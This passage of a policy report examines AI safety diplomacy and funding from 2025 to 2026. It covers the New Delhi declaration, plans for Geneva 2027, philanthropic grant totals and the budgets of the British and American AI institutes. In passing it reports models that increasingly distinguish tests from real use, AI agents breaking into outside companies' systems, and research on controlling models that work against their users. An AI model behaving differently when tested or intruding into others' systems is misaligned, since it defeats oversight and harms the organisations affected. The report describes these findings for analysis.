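| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons about adoption |
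| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on training workers |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a playbook on energy-efficient, resilient AI |

Under the third theme, the governments recognized the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They added that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important, but they didn't explain what those aspects were, so the phrase could mean anything from stolen passwords to engineered viruses.

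The absence of safety from the New Delhi draft matters less than it seems, because governments in Paris had mentioned safety mainly to praise earlier summits.

The organisers had earlier proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which became the Trusted AI Commons. The new name alone proves little, but the draft also omitted the dangers that "safety" had referred to in Seoul.

Newspapers reported different numbers of signatories, mostly because they counted on different days. India's IT ministry recorded 88 endorsers on 21 February. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the ministry's total to 91, as quoted in Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration*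 (2026). Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) dates that total to 24 February.

### What the companies promised

AI companies made new promises in New Delhi, after making none on safety in Paris. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments a pair of safety commitments, but that description is too favourable. Both were voluntary. The participants included leading frontier developers and four Indian organisations, which IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* named as Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

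The first commitment was to analyse how people use AI systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. Governments could use these figures to study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second was to work on evaluating models in more languages and cultural settings, with shared datasets and benchmarks for languages underrepresented in existing tests. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, participants remained free to choose which tools and evaluation methods to use.

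These promises were much weaker than the ones from Seoul. A company could keep both while releasing a model that had failed every test for dangerous capabilities.

The language commitment could still help with safety. Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A model that refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent might therefore explain it in a language that nobody tested. The Forum cited the New Delhi commitments as recognition of this gap and applied multilingual evaluation to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks.

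Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the commitment clear, "albeit nonbinding", and credited years of research and advocacy by language specialists. The commitment may prove useful to safety researchers, although those who wrote it were thinking mainly about whether AI works well for people who don't speak English.

### Why the United States could sign

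At the New Delhi summit, the American delegate, President Trump's science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI. Bhavsar (2026) reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that the United States nevertheless endorsed the declaration, along with China, the EU and the United Kingdom.

A government that opposes global governance could sign the draft without contradicting itself. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, and the governments promised to respect national sovereignty. They mostly "took note" of the summit's products or "recognized" them, which does not oblige a country to join or pay for anything. They created no regulator and set no enforceable rules.

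The draft also lacked most of what the Americans had disliked in Paris. It still included international cooperation but no longer mentioned inclusivity or diversity, and it discussed energy in terms of efficiency and infrastructure.

Warmer relations between the United States and India probably helped as well. The two countries had quarrelled over India's purchases of discounted Russian oil, but India decided to join an American-led group on AI, whose members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Fortune described the decision as a sign of a significant warming. Washington also had little reason to disrupt its host's closing ceremony over a text that placed no obligations on the United States.

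Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its refusal to sign in Paris, because the New Delhi draft was even vaguer on global governance. Britain may have lowered its standard, or decided that a second refusal would achieve nothing.

The long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of agreement about AI. The United States and China did sign the same text for the first time since Bletchley, but at Bletchley both had acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

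### Plans for Geneva

Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced at the New Delhi summit that Geneva would host the next summit and the United Arab Emirates the 2028 one, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Swiss federal department responsible for communications had cited the summits' growing geopolitical importance as a reason to host one, in a paper written before New Delhi and since released (UVEK, 2026).

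In July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister who heads that department, said he wanted the United Nations to provide "minimal" regulation and the industry to certify companies for good practice. He also said he would regret it if AI's risks dominated the outcome of the summit, according to Moneycab's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*. Switzerland planned to invite the leaders of past host countries and of its neighbours. From other countries, it mainly planned to invite the ministers responsible for AI, which Rösti expected to produce more concrete results. He may be right, since a minister who works on AI every week can negotiate details that a head of government would leave to an aide.

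On 12 August the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities for the 2027 Geneva AI summit. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the official page of the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists the priorities as using AI for prosperity and progress, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The council left the framework open enough to respond to new developments. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who had led CERN for a decade, as its delegate to shape the programme and bring in governments and scientists.

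The core summit has a budget of about 6 million Swiss francs. PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* reported that sponsors may contribute, but that the government ruled out giving them any influence over the official agenda or the political results. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) called the budget modest compared with those of earlier summits. It also reported that Rösti aims for a joint declaration in Geneva, which governments would develop further in the Emirates a year later.

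Blick asked Rösti in September whether the government was underestimating the danger. He replied that he did not want to stifle innovation, and that Switzerland's direct democracy could absorb risks without excessive regulation. That is a reasonable answer about how Swiss hospitals or banks use AI but a poor one about frontier models, because Swiss voters have no say over what American and Chinese companies train. Rösti had conceded in July that the United States would not wait for Swiss recommendations.

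On 2 October, members of all six groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, called for a more ambitious summit. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reported that they wanted it to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. Gerhard Andrey, a Green, warned against underestimating the situation, and Isabelle Chappuis, from the Centre party, pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

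According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, their parallel motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. These standards would be based on the models' capabilities and effects. The government would also have to support an international network for shared safety standards, with independent evaluation and verification, and strengthen Swiss work on the technical infrastructure.

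Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories went further in a separate motion, asking the government to use the Geneva summit to start a process towards a legally binding treaty on severe AI risks. The government partly shared the concern but rejected the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

A few days later, on 19 November, the Federal Council said it was ready to accept the cross-party motions, without giving reasons. The two answers are compatible, because a country can promote minimum standards without wanting a treaty to enforce them, and the word "minimum" leaves Rösti considerable room to interpret it. The National Council decides next, and a motion binds the government only if both chambers pass it.

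In a column for Inside IT later that month, Andrey wrote that the government had hesitated at first and then become keen on the idea. As one of the motion's backers, he is not a neutral judge. He also proposed turning Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity into an independent testing body for AI, much as the country's Spiez laboratory tests chemical and biological hazards. He noted that manufacturers currently do most of the testing of their own models.

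### Where the safety work went

The declarations support the view that New Delhi completed the turn away from safety that began in Paris. Governments still praised the earlier work on safety in the Paris declaration but no longer mentioned it in the New Delhi draft. France and India chose those agendas, and another host might have chosen differently. But dozens of other governments endorsed the results, and the risk thresholds discussed in Seoul were still missing.

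A more hopeful interpretation is that safety work continued elsewhere after it lost its central place at the summits. The second International AI Safety Report is the best evidence for this. More than 100 experts, again led by Bengio, published it in early February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. They found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave after release. They also counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, so companies had kept working on their Seoul commitments after governments stopped asking about them. At the New Delhi summit, Britain announced money for the Alignment Project, UK AISI's fund for alignment research.

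The United Nations took over some of the diplomacy, as European officials had suggested at the time of the Paris summit. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres opened it with a call for urgent regulation. Moneycab reported that he also warned about the carbon emissions of data centres and that 17 countries launched a coalition to protect children. Because the forum had to deal with every country's concerns, severe risks from frontier models again had to compete with many other subjects.

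The United States and China opened a narrower channel. Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement also followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Beijing preferred the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

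This is consistent with the American position in New Delhi, because the administration had rejected global governance and a conversation with one rival falls short of that. Rösti estimates that the two countries together hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity, so an agreement between them could do more for safety than a declaration with 91 signatories. But a channel for incidents is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, and other governments are not part of it.

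The work continued, as the hopeful interpretation holds, but moving it out of the summits removed some of the pressure on companies. Bengio's experts can describe a danger in detail, but they cannot set companies a deadline, as the Seoul summit did, or ask a company to explain itself. When the US and Chinese governments announced their dialogue, it had produced no public standards.

Summit agendas, one of several indicators, also meet this report's test for an attention winter. Severe risks took up less of the agenda in February 2025 than in 2024, and less again a year later, and the first Swiss plans barely changed that. The evidence of a recovery dates only from autumn 2026, and most of it is promises. If Rösti does seek minimum standards based on what models can do, governments in Geneva will resume work on the thresholds that their ministers left unfinished in Seoul three years earlier.

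## Did philanthropic funding fall after Paris?

Philanthropists gave more to AI safety in 2025, the year of the Paris summit, than in 2024, and they expected to give far more in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. But several smaller funds shrank or closed over the same period, including one that individual researchers had relied on.

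### The main funders

The fullest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is itself a small funder. Anyone can post a project on its website, and donors choose which ones to support.

Most of the others are little known outside the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it directs is in grants they make on its recommendation. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from over a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) specialises in filling urgent funding gaps. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds academic research.

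Three more funders opened or started giving at scale in 2026. BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that now also makes grants. Lightcone Commons lets several donors share one panel of evaluators. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September.

| Funder ($ millions) | 2024 | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 409 (351 on the 2024 definition) | 1,000 | Its own forecast of commitments |
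| OpenAI Foundation | At least 2 | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Under 30 | 60 | 200 | A target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | Unknown | 30 | 100 | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | Unknown | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
| SFF | 41 | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | – | – | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
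| AISTOF | Unknown | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | Unknown | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 11 | Grants to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unknown | Unknown | 10 | A multi-year pledge divided by its length |
| Manifund | Unknown | 6 | 8 | Donations to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 5–6 | 1 | 4 | Mostly money left when the old fund closed |
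| **Total** | – | **about 566** | **about 1,850** | |

Leaving aside OpenAI's handful of grants, only four of these funders have usable figures for both 2024 and 2025. Using Coefficient's own definition for both years, together they gave at most about $245 million in 2024 and about $447 million in 2025, a rise of more than 80 per cent. Coefficient and Longview each more than doubled their giving. SFF gave about 15 per cent less, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave less than a quarter of its 2024 total.

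SFF's total fell by $6 million in 2025, the year of the Paris summit. That was less than the $8 million it had gained in 2024, and the total was still above the $33 million of 2023. In 2026 it rebounded to $64 million. Tallinn put $34.1 million into that year's main round, about as much as SFF had recommended in all of 2025. He also promised $10 million to Lightcone Commons on condition that others matched it, so he was not cutting back. But almost all of SFF's own growth came from the other $29 million, which Dustin Moskovitz gave after joining that year as its second funder. He already dominated the field as the main donor behind Coefficient.

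### How solid are the totals?

The 2026 total of $1.85 billion is a generous forecast for several reasons. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it planned to give across all its causes, including animal welfare. Longview said in its hiring materials that it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, but it later took the page down and now says only that it expects the year to be "substantially bigger" than the last. Manifund has two figures for AISTOF in 2026, $40 million in the bulletin and $25 million in its grants database.

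The 2025 total is probably too low, which exaggerates the growth. It counts Astralis's unknown 2025 figure as zero, although Astralis had deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months and some of that must have gone out before 2026. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million in 2025.

Some money is also counted twice. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. When the LTFF closed, it sent most of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons, so about $2 million is in both rows. The $29 million from Moskovitz may be the largest overlap, if Coefficient counts it towards its billion. Manifund thinks the double counting does not substantially change the overall picture, and the traceable overlaps are small compared with a rise of well over a billion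 dollars.

The gap between commitments and payments is larger. Coefficient recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with a three-year, $68 million grant. The full amount counts towards 2026, but equal payments would give Epoch only about $23 million a year. If many of the year's big grants work this way, researchers had much less than $1.85 billion to spend in 2026. Averaging Coefficient's commitments over 2025 and 2026 corrects for this a little, and gives about $675 million a year, four times the 2024 figure.

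A stricter test counts only what funders had visibly committed by the autumn and ignores the forecasts. Coefficient's public database showed $287 million for 2026 in mid-October, and three large grants that Coefficient had announced but not yet entered there add at least $240 million. Astralis said in August that it had already mobilised more than $60 million, and Tallinn's share of the SFF round was $34 million. These commitments total about $620 million, which already exceeds the whole 2025 list, even without Moskovitz's share of SFF or any funding from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and the other funders. Because a funding winter would require a lower total for more than a year, philanthropy cannot have had one by the end of 2026.

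### Why the counts disagree

An older estimate put Coefficient's 2024 giving at about $64 million, compared with the $168 million that Coefficient now reports. The older figure probably covers fewer kinds of work. Coefficient's total includes grants to train new researchers and to protect a model's files from theft, which a count of alignment research might leave out.

The public database also keeps changing, because Coefficient adds grants months after making them and sometimes moves them between years or categories. In two weeks of September 2026, the 2025 total for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, although no grantee had to return money. Other grants are missing altogether. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but the database had only $324 million for its entire AI fund that year.

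These differences alone could make funding appear to rise or fall sharply. Coefficient's giving doubled in 2025, but comparing the old $64 million figure with the new $351 million one would suggest that it grew more than fivefold.

The small apparent drop between estimates for 2024 and 2025 is not good evidence of a decline either, because the estimates almost certainly count different things as AI safety philanthropy. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropy for climate change, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, with a midpoint of $600 million, compared with Manifund's estimate of $566 million for 2025. But the four funders with known figures gave no more than $245 million between them in 2024, and it is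 hard to see who else could have given the rest of the amount implied by Coefficient Giving's estimate.

### Compared with climate and with data centres

If philanthropists do commit $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, climate philanthropy at its 2023 level would be only five to eight times as large, so AI safety funding would no longer be negligible by comparison.

Technology companies spend far more on AI than philanthropists spend on AI safety. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' capital spending was $410 billion in 2025 and is planned to reach $725 billion in 2026. Most of this goes into data centres and chips. Philanthropic funding for AI safety equalled roughly 0.14 per cent of the companies' capital spending in 2025 and would equal about 0.26 per cent in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet later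 raised their plans, so the 2026 percentage may turn out slightly lower.

On these figures, philanthropic funding grew faster than capital spending, so the ratio between them moved in an unexpected direction. We wouldn't expect the two sums to match, because a safety researcher's main cost is salary and checking a model doesn't require a second data centre. The ratio also leaves out the companies' own spending on safety.

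### Why Coefficient Giving grew

Coefficient's increase was so large that the reasons for it matter to the whole field. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave two reasons in September 2026. The first was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. They had come to expect it sooner because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI systems that write software on their own, AI companies' revenue growth, and their own daily use of the technology.

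The second reason was that a large amount of new philanthropic money might be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving reasons that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, when new donors may be looking for groups that can use much larger sums. This makes sense if the new money arrives, but if it doesn't, Coefficient will have encouraged its grantees to expand to budgets that only Coefficient can fund.

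Neither reason has anything to do with summits. The first also bears out the expectation that safety research would gain from an AI boom.

Part of the growth in 2025 also came from making up for an earlier delay. In its 2025 post, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI made technical safety work more worthwhile, and that it was "playing catch-up". If it had acted sooner, its 2024 figure would have been higher and the rise afterwards smaller.

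The money came in very large pieces. In August 2026 alone Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, in its entire history, during the first eight or nine months of 2026. The largest AI safety grants it named were:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation for alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving |
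| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Expanding research on controlling AI systems that might work against their users |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Roughly tripling its capacity |
| Institute led by Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to start | Drawing leading mathematicians into AI safety |

Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got his grant 12 days after first speaking to Coefficient. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient must fund some weak projects that a slower committee would have rejected, but it says it still turns down many good proposals. It describes staff time as the main limit on its growth and sees more promising projects than people to work on them, which is the opposite of the problem funders have in a winter.

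Coefficient also tried to encourage more demand for its grants. It urged strong grantees to ask for larger budgets, including for computing power and salaries competitive with those at AI companies. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a search for people to found new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Established organisations were already benefiting in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a Californian research group with a research staff of 15, raised enough that year to plan for more than 30 researchers. Its principal supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, a Georgetown University research centre and an industry fund.

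### The OpenAI Foundation's promises

A newer and richer funder could eventually overtake Coefficient. When OpenAI reorganised as a profit-making company in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept a large stake. It had begun the year with about $14 million on hand. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth $167 billion by the end of December, which is more than the Gates Foundation has.

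The foundation promised more as its assets grew. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience, without giving a deadline. In March 2026 it made a firmer promise to grant $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, as WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reported.

The nonprofit had given little to AI safety. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, and Observer found two safety grants in that total: $1 million to an industry-backed AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping control of AI smarter than people. In 2025 the nonprofit gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to American community groups, and Manifund counts none of the $41 million as AI safety funding.

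AI resilience is also broader than AI safety research. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba lists four areas for the programme he leads: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Work to prevent pandemics and defend computer systems may reduce severe harm from AI, but it need not involve studying AI. Better air filters in public buildings, for example, would reduce such harm without any AI research. Research on whether chatbots harm teenagers' friendships is worthwhile, but few people would call it research on severe risks.

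In June 2026, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would publish them soon. At the start of November, Manifund still could not find a list of the grants, so nobody outside the foundation can say how much of the money is for model safety or who received it.

The foundation does publish other grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named projects that would receive it. Two weeks later, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named all 163 nonprofits sharing $50 million. The delay on AI safety may be because the resilience team had only three publicly named members and some work on biological threats is too sensitive to describe, but the foundation could presumably still name at least one alignment laboratory.

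The OpenAI Foundation deserves credit for approving money quickly. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months, ahead of schedule, and had paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article based on the New York Times's reporting. At the end of September it had paid less than $200 million of the more than $750 million it had approved by then. Health research and community projects account for much of both sums.

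Manifund's forecast of $250 million for AI safety from OpenAI's programme is a guess, since the programme has no published grants. Without that money, the total for 2026 falls to about $1.6 billion, still nearly three times the total for 2025, so the growth in the field's funding doesn't so far depend on OpenAI's promises.

### The funds that shrank or closed

Four cases, however, suggest a decline. The LTFF is the most serious, because it had been a main source of small grants since 2017. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it recorded 20 grants worth $1.2 million, and in August 2026 its parent organisation, EA Funds, closed it.

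The fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed, so lack of money probably doesn't explain the closure. Its outgoing managers blamed, in part, institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. They sent about $2.8 million to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and some of the managers planned to continue grantmaking elsewhere. EA Funds used the remaining $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time head. Even so, applicants in 2025 faced a fund making a fraction of its usual grants.

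The second case is the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in late 2023 with just over $10 million. In its last large round, it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026.

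The fund seems to be ending mainly because it has spent its money. Its founding companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have far more revenue than in 2023, but no one has announced that they will add more money. This is a small withdrawal of funding, though three of the four now support the Alignment Project, a larger pooled fund that AISI runs.

The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses it, and took no applications in autumn 2026. The institute gave $7.1 million to eight recipients in 2025, including $1 million to the media company HITRECORD. Its only open programme pays people who make online content about AI's dangers. The institute appears to be moving from training researchers to persuading the public, which may help AI safety but does less for research.

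The fourth case is the Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, which once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, this funding seems not to have materialised, and the plan has disappeared from the foundation's website. That amount would have made the foundation one of the larger funders in 2025, so the missing money is a disappointment, but it is not a fall in spending because the money was apparently never given.

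These losses are small in dollar terms. The LTFF and the AI Safety Fund had together been giving perhaps $10 million a year, while Coefficient's commitments rose by $183 million in 2025 alone. None of the four organisations is known to have blamed the Paris summit or a loss of interest in AI risk. But the losses do suggest that growth among the largest funders did not protect every smaller fund.

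### Did small applicants lose out?

Total funding doesn't show how the money is distributed. Resolution's $160 million is more than four times what the LTFF gave in total, across more than 820 grants. If one new laboratory got that much while a hundred independent researchers got nothing, funding would have risen, but many people would still be out of work.

The large funders mostly choose their own grantees, so an unknown researcher with a good idea may never learn that the money exists. Coefficient usually finds projects through its own research, although it accepts applications for fieldbuilding and now for new organisations. Longview had no open calls in November 2026, Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals, and Astralis does not take unsolicited requests. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. FAR.AI makes smaller grants to academics and independent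 researchers from $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people whom trusted experts nominate, because it has too few staff to evaluate more.

Manifund marks only six funders on its list as open to general applications. They gave about $42 million in 2025 and expected to give more than three times as much in 2026, about $142 million. Their share of the total was roughly 8 per cent in both years.

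Combined giving by SFF and the LTFF, the two open funders with figures for 2024, fell from about $46 million that year to $36 million in 2025, the year of the Paris summit. SFF's average grant in 2025 was about $390,000, too large for most people working alone, and the LTFF had nearly stopped making grants. But Manifund supported 144 projects that year with $6 million, and Coefficient still paid for some people to train for a career in the field. On this evidence, small applicants fared worse than large organisations in 2025, and some probably fared worse than they had the year before.

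Replacements for the LTFF's grants arrived in 2026. BlueDot gave less than $10,000 in total grants in 2025. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,181 rapid grants averaging about $3,000, and 95 career transition grants averaging about $59,000. A rapid grant can pay for some computing time or a workshop, but not for a year of someone's work. The career transition grants are closer to what the LTFF offered. They totaled $5.7 million in about six months, as much as the LTFF used to give in a year.

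But the two programmes serve slightly different people. BlueDot's larger grants are for people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A researcher who switched three years ago and wants to keep working independently has to look elsewhere, perhaps to Manifund or the Transformative AI Fund, which had not published any grants by November. Lightcone Commons could be the most important of the new options, with about $45 million in its first round and plans for monthly rounds, but it had not published its grantees by then either.

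Several funders that had money were also slow or confusing to deal with. SFF's chief executive admitted that its 2026 round had caused delays and uncertainty, and that some applications its evaluators recommended went unfunded. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and had announced no winners by 1 November, although decisions on two were due in the summer. A university can usually wait a few months for a decision, but a researcher between contracts may have to take another job.

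Demand for small grants still far exceeded supply. In summer 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money was enough for 33.

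## Did governments cut their support?

Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in the first half of 2025. Neither government closed its institute or cut its budget deeply. Britain planned to spend slightly less, but in October 2026 it promised £120 million more. American funding stayed near $10 million a year.

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, treated both renamings as part of a wider retreat. His main example was a statement on AI that the leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, issued in Canada in 2025. The statement did not include the word "safety", although the G7's code of conduct from two years earlier covered testing for biological threats. Kraus put most of the blame on the Trump administration, but also mentioned competition with China, pressure from industry and growing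 profits from AI.

Nearly all his evidence concerns declarations, laws and names, so it needs checking against mandates and budgets.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute from February 2025 | AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI from autumn 2026 |
| Mandate | Lost bias and free speech, gained criminal misuse | Gained the promotion of American AI and the tracking of competition with China |
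| Annual budget | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million planned, before the extra £120 million | $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026 |

### Britain's institute

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". That was not quite true, because the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

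Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he added that the government had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Loss of control therefore remained among the institute's concerns despite its new name.

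Bias is a serious problem in software that ranks job applicants, for example, but studying it falls outside research on severe harm from advanced AI, so losing that work doesn't count towards a winter. The criminal misuse team could count, because on a fixed budget, assigning researchers to fraud leaves fewer to study whether models deceive their testers.

The institute's budget changed little. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government set aside £240 million for the institute in June 2025, four months after the Paris summit. DSIT (2025), the department that houses the institute, later divided that sum into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. It described the money as enough "to maintain current operations".

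DSIT planned to cut the institute's budget by £6 million, or 9 per cent, to £60 million. If inflation ran at 2 per cent, a flat £60 million would lose another 6 per cent of its value by 2029/30. DSIT warned that its figures were only a guide, because it wanted to move money between years, so the £6 million cut may mean little. But over the same period it planned to more than double the budget of ARIA, the agency for high-risk science. In autumn 2025 ministers seem to have wanted to keep the institute running but seen no particular need for it to grow.

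A year later the government changed its plans. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers. If it covers the three years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year, two-thirds more than DSIT had planned.

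The rest of the package shows that totals for "AI security" can overstate spending on safety research. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology industry's trade body, techUK, counted more than £415 million under that heading, including £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in computer systems and £60 million for a national cyber shield. Those programmes mostly use AI to defend against attacks, which may well save lives but adds little to the understanding of AI models. One smaller item is closer to safety research. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the government will spend £40 million on a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

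### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also distributes money from other funders through the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for alignment research that it launched in summer 2025. Researchers apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI can also give them more cloud computing than most academics could afford, and the time of an alignment researcher who helps shape their work. Private investors offer venture capital to those whose work might become a product.

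The fund began with just over £15 million. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said this "doesn’t seem huge" and called the research agenda surprisingly theoretical, with topics from information theory, game theory and cognitive science. That breadth is useful if existing methods fail on more capable systems, since the fund can then draw on people who have never worked on AI. It also means some projects may produce nothing a developer can use for years.

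By February 2026 the pool had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first 60 projects came from eight countries. Their average grant was probably below £450,000, since that amount would have used up the whole pool and UK AISI planned a second round for that summer.

Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the project's backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Australia's AI safety institute, two British public funders of science, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, lists Canada's safety institute among the original backers.

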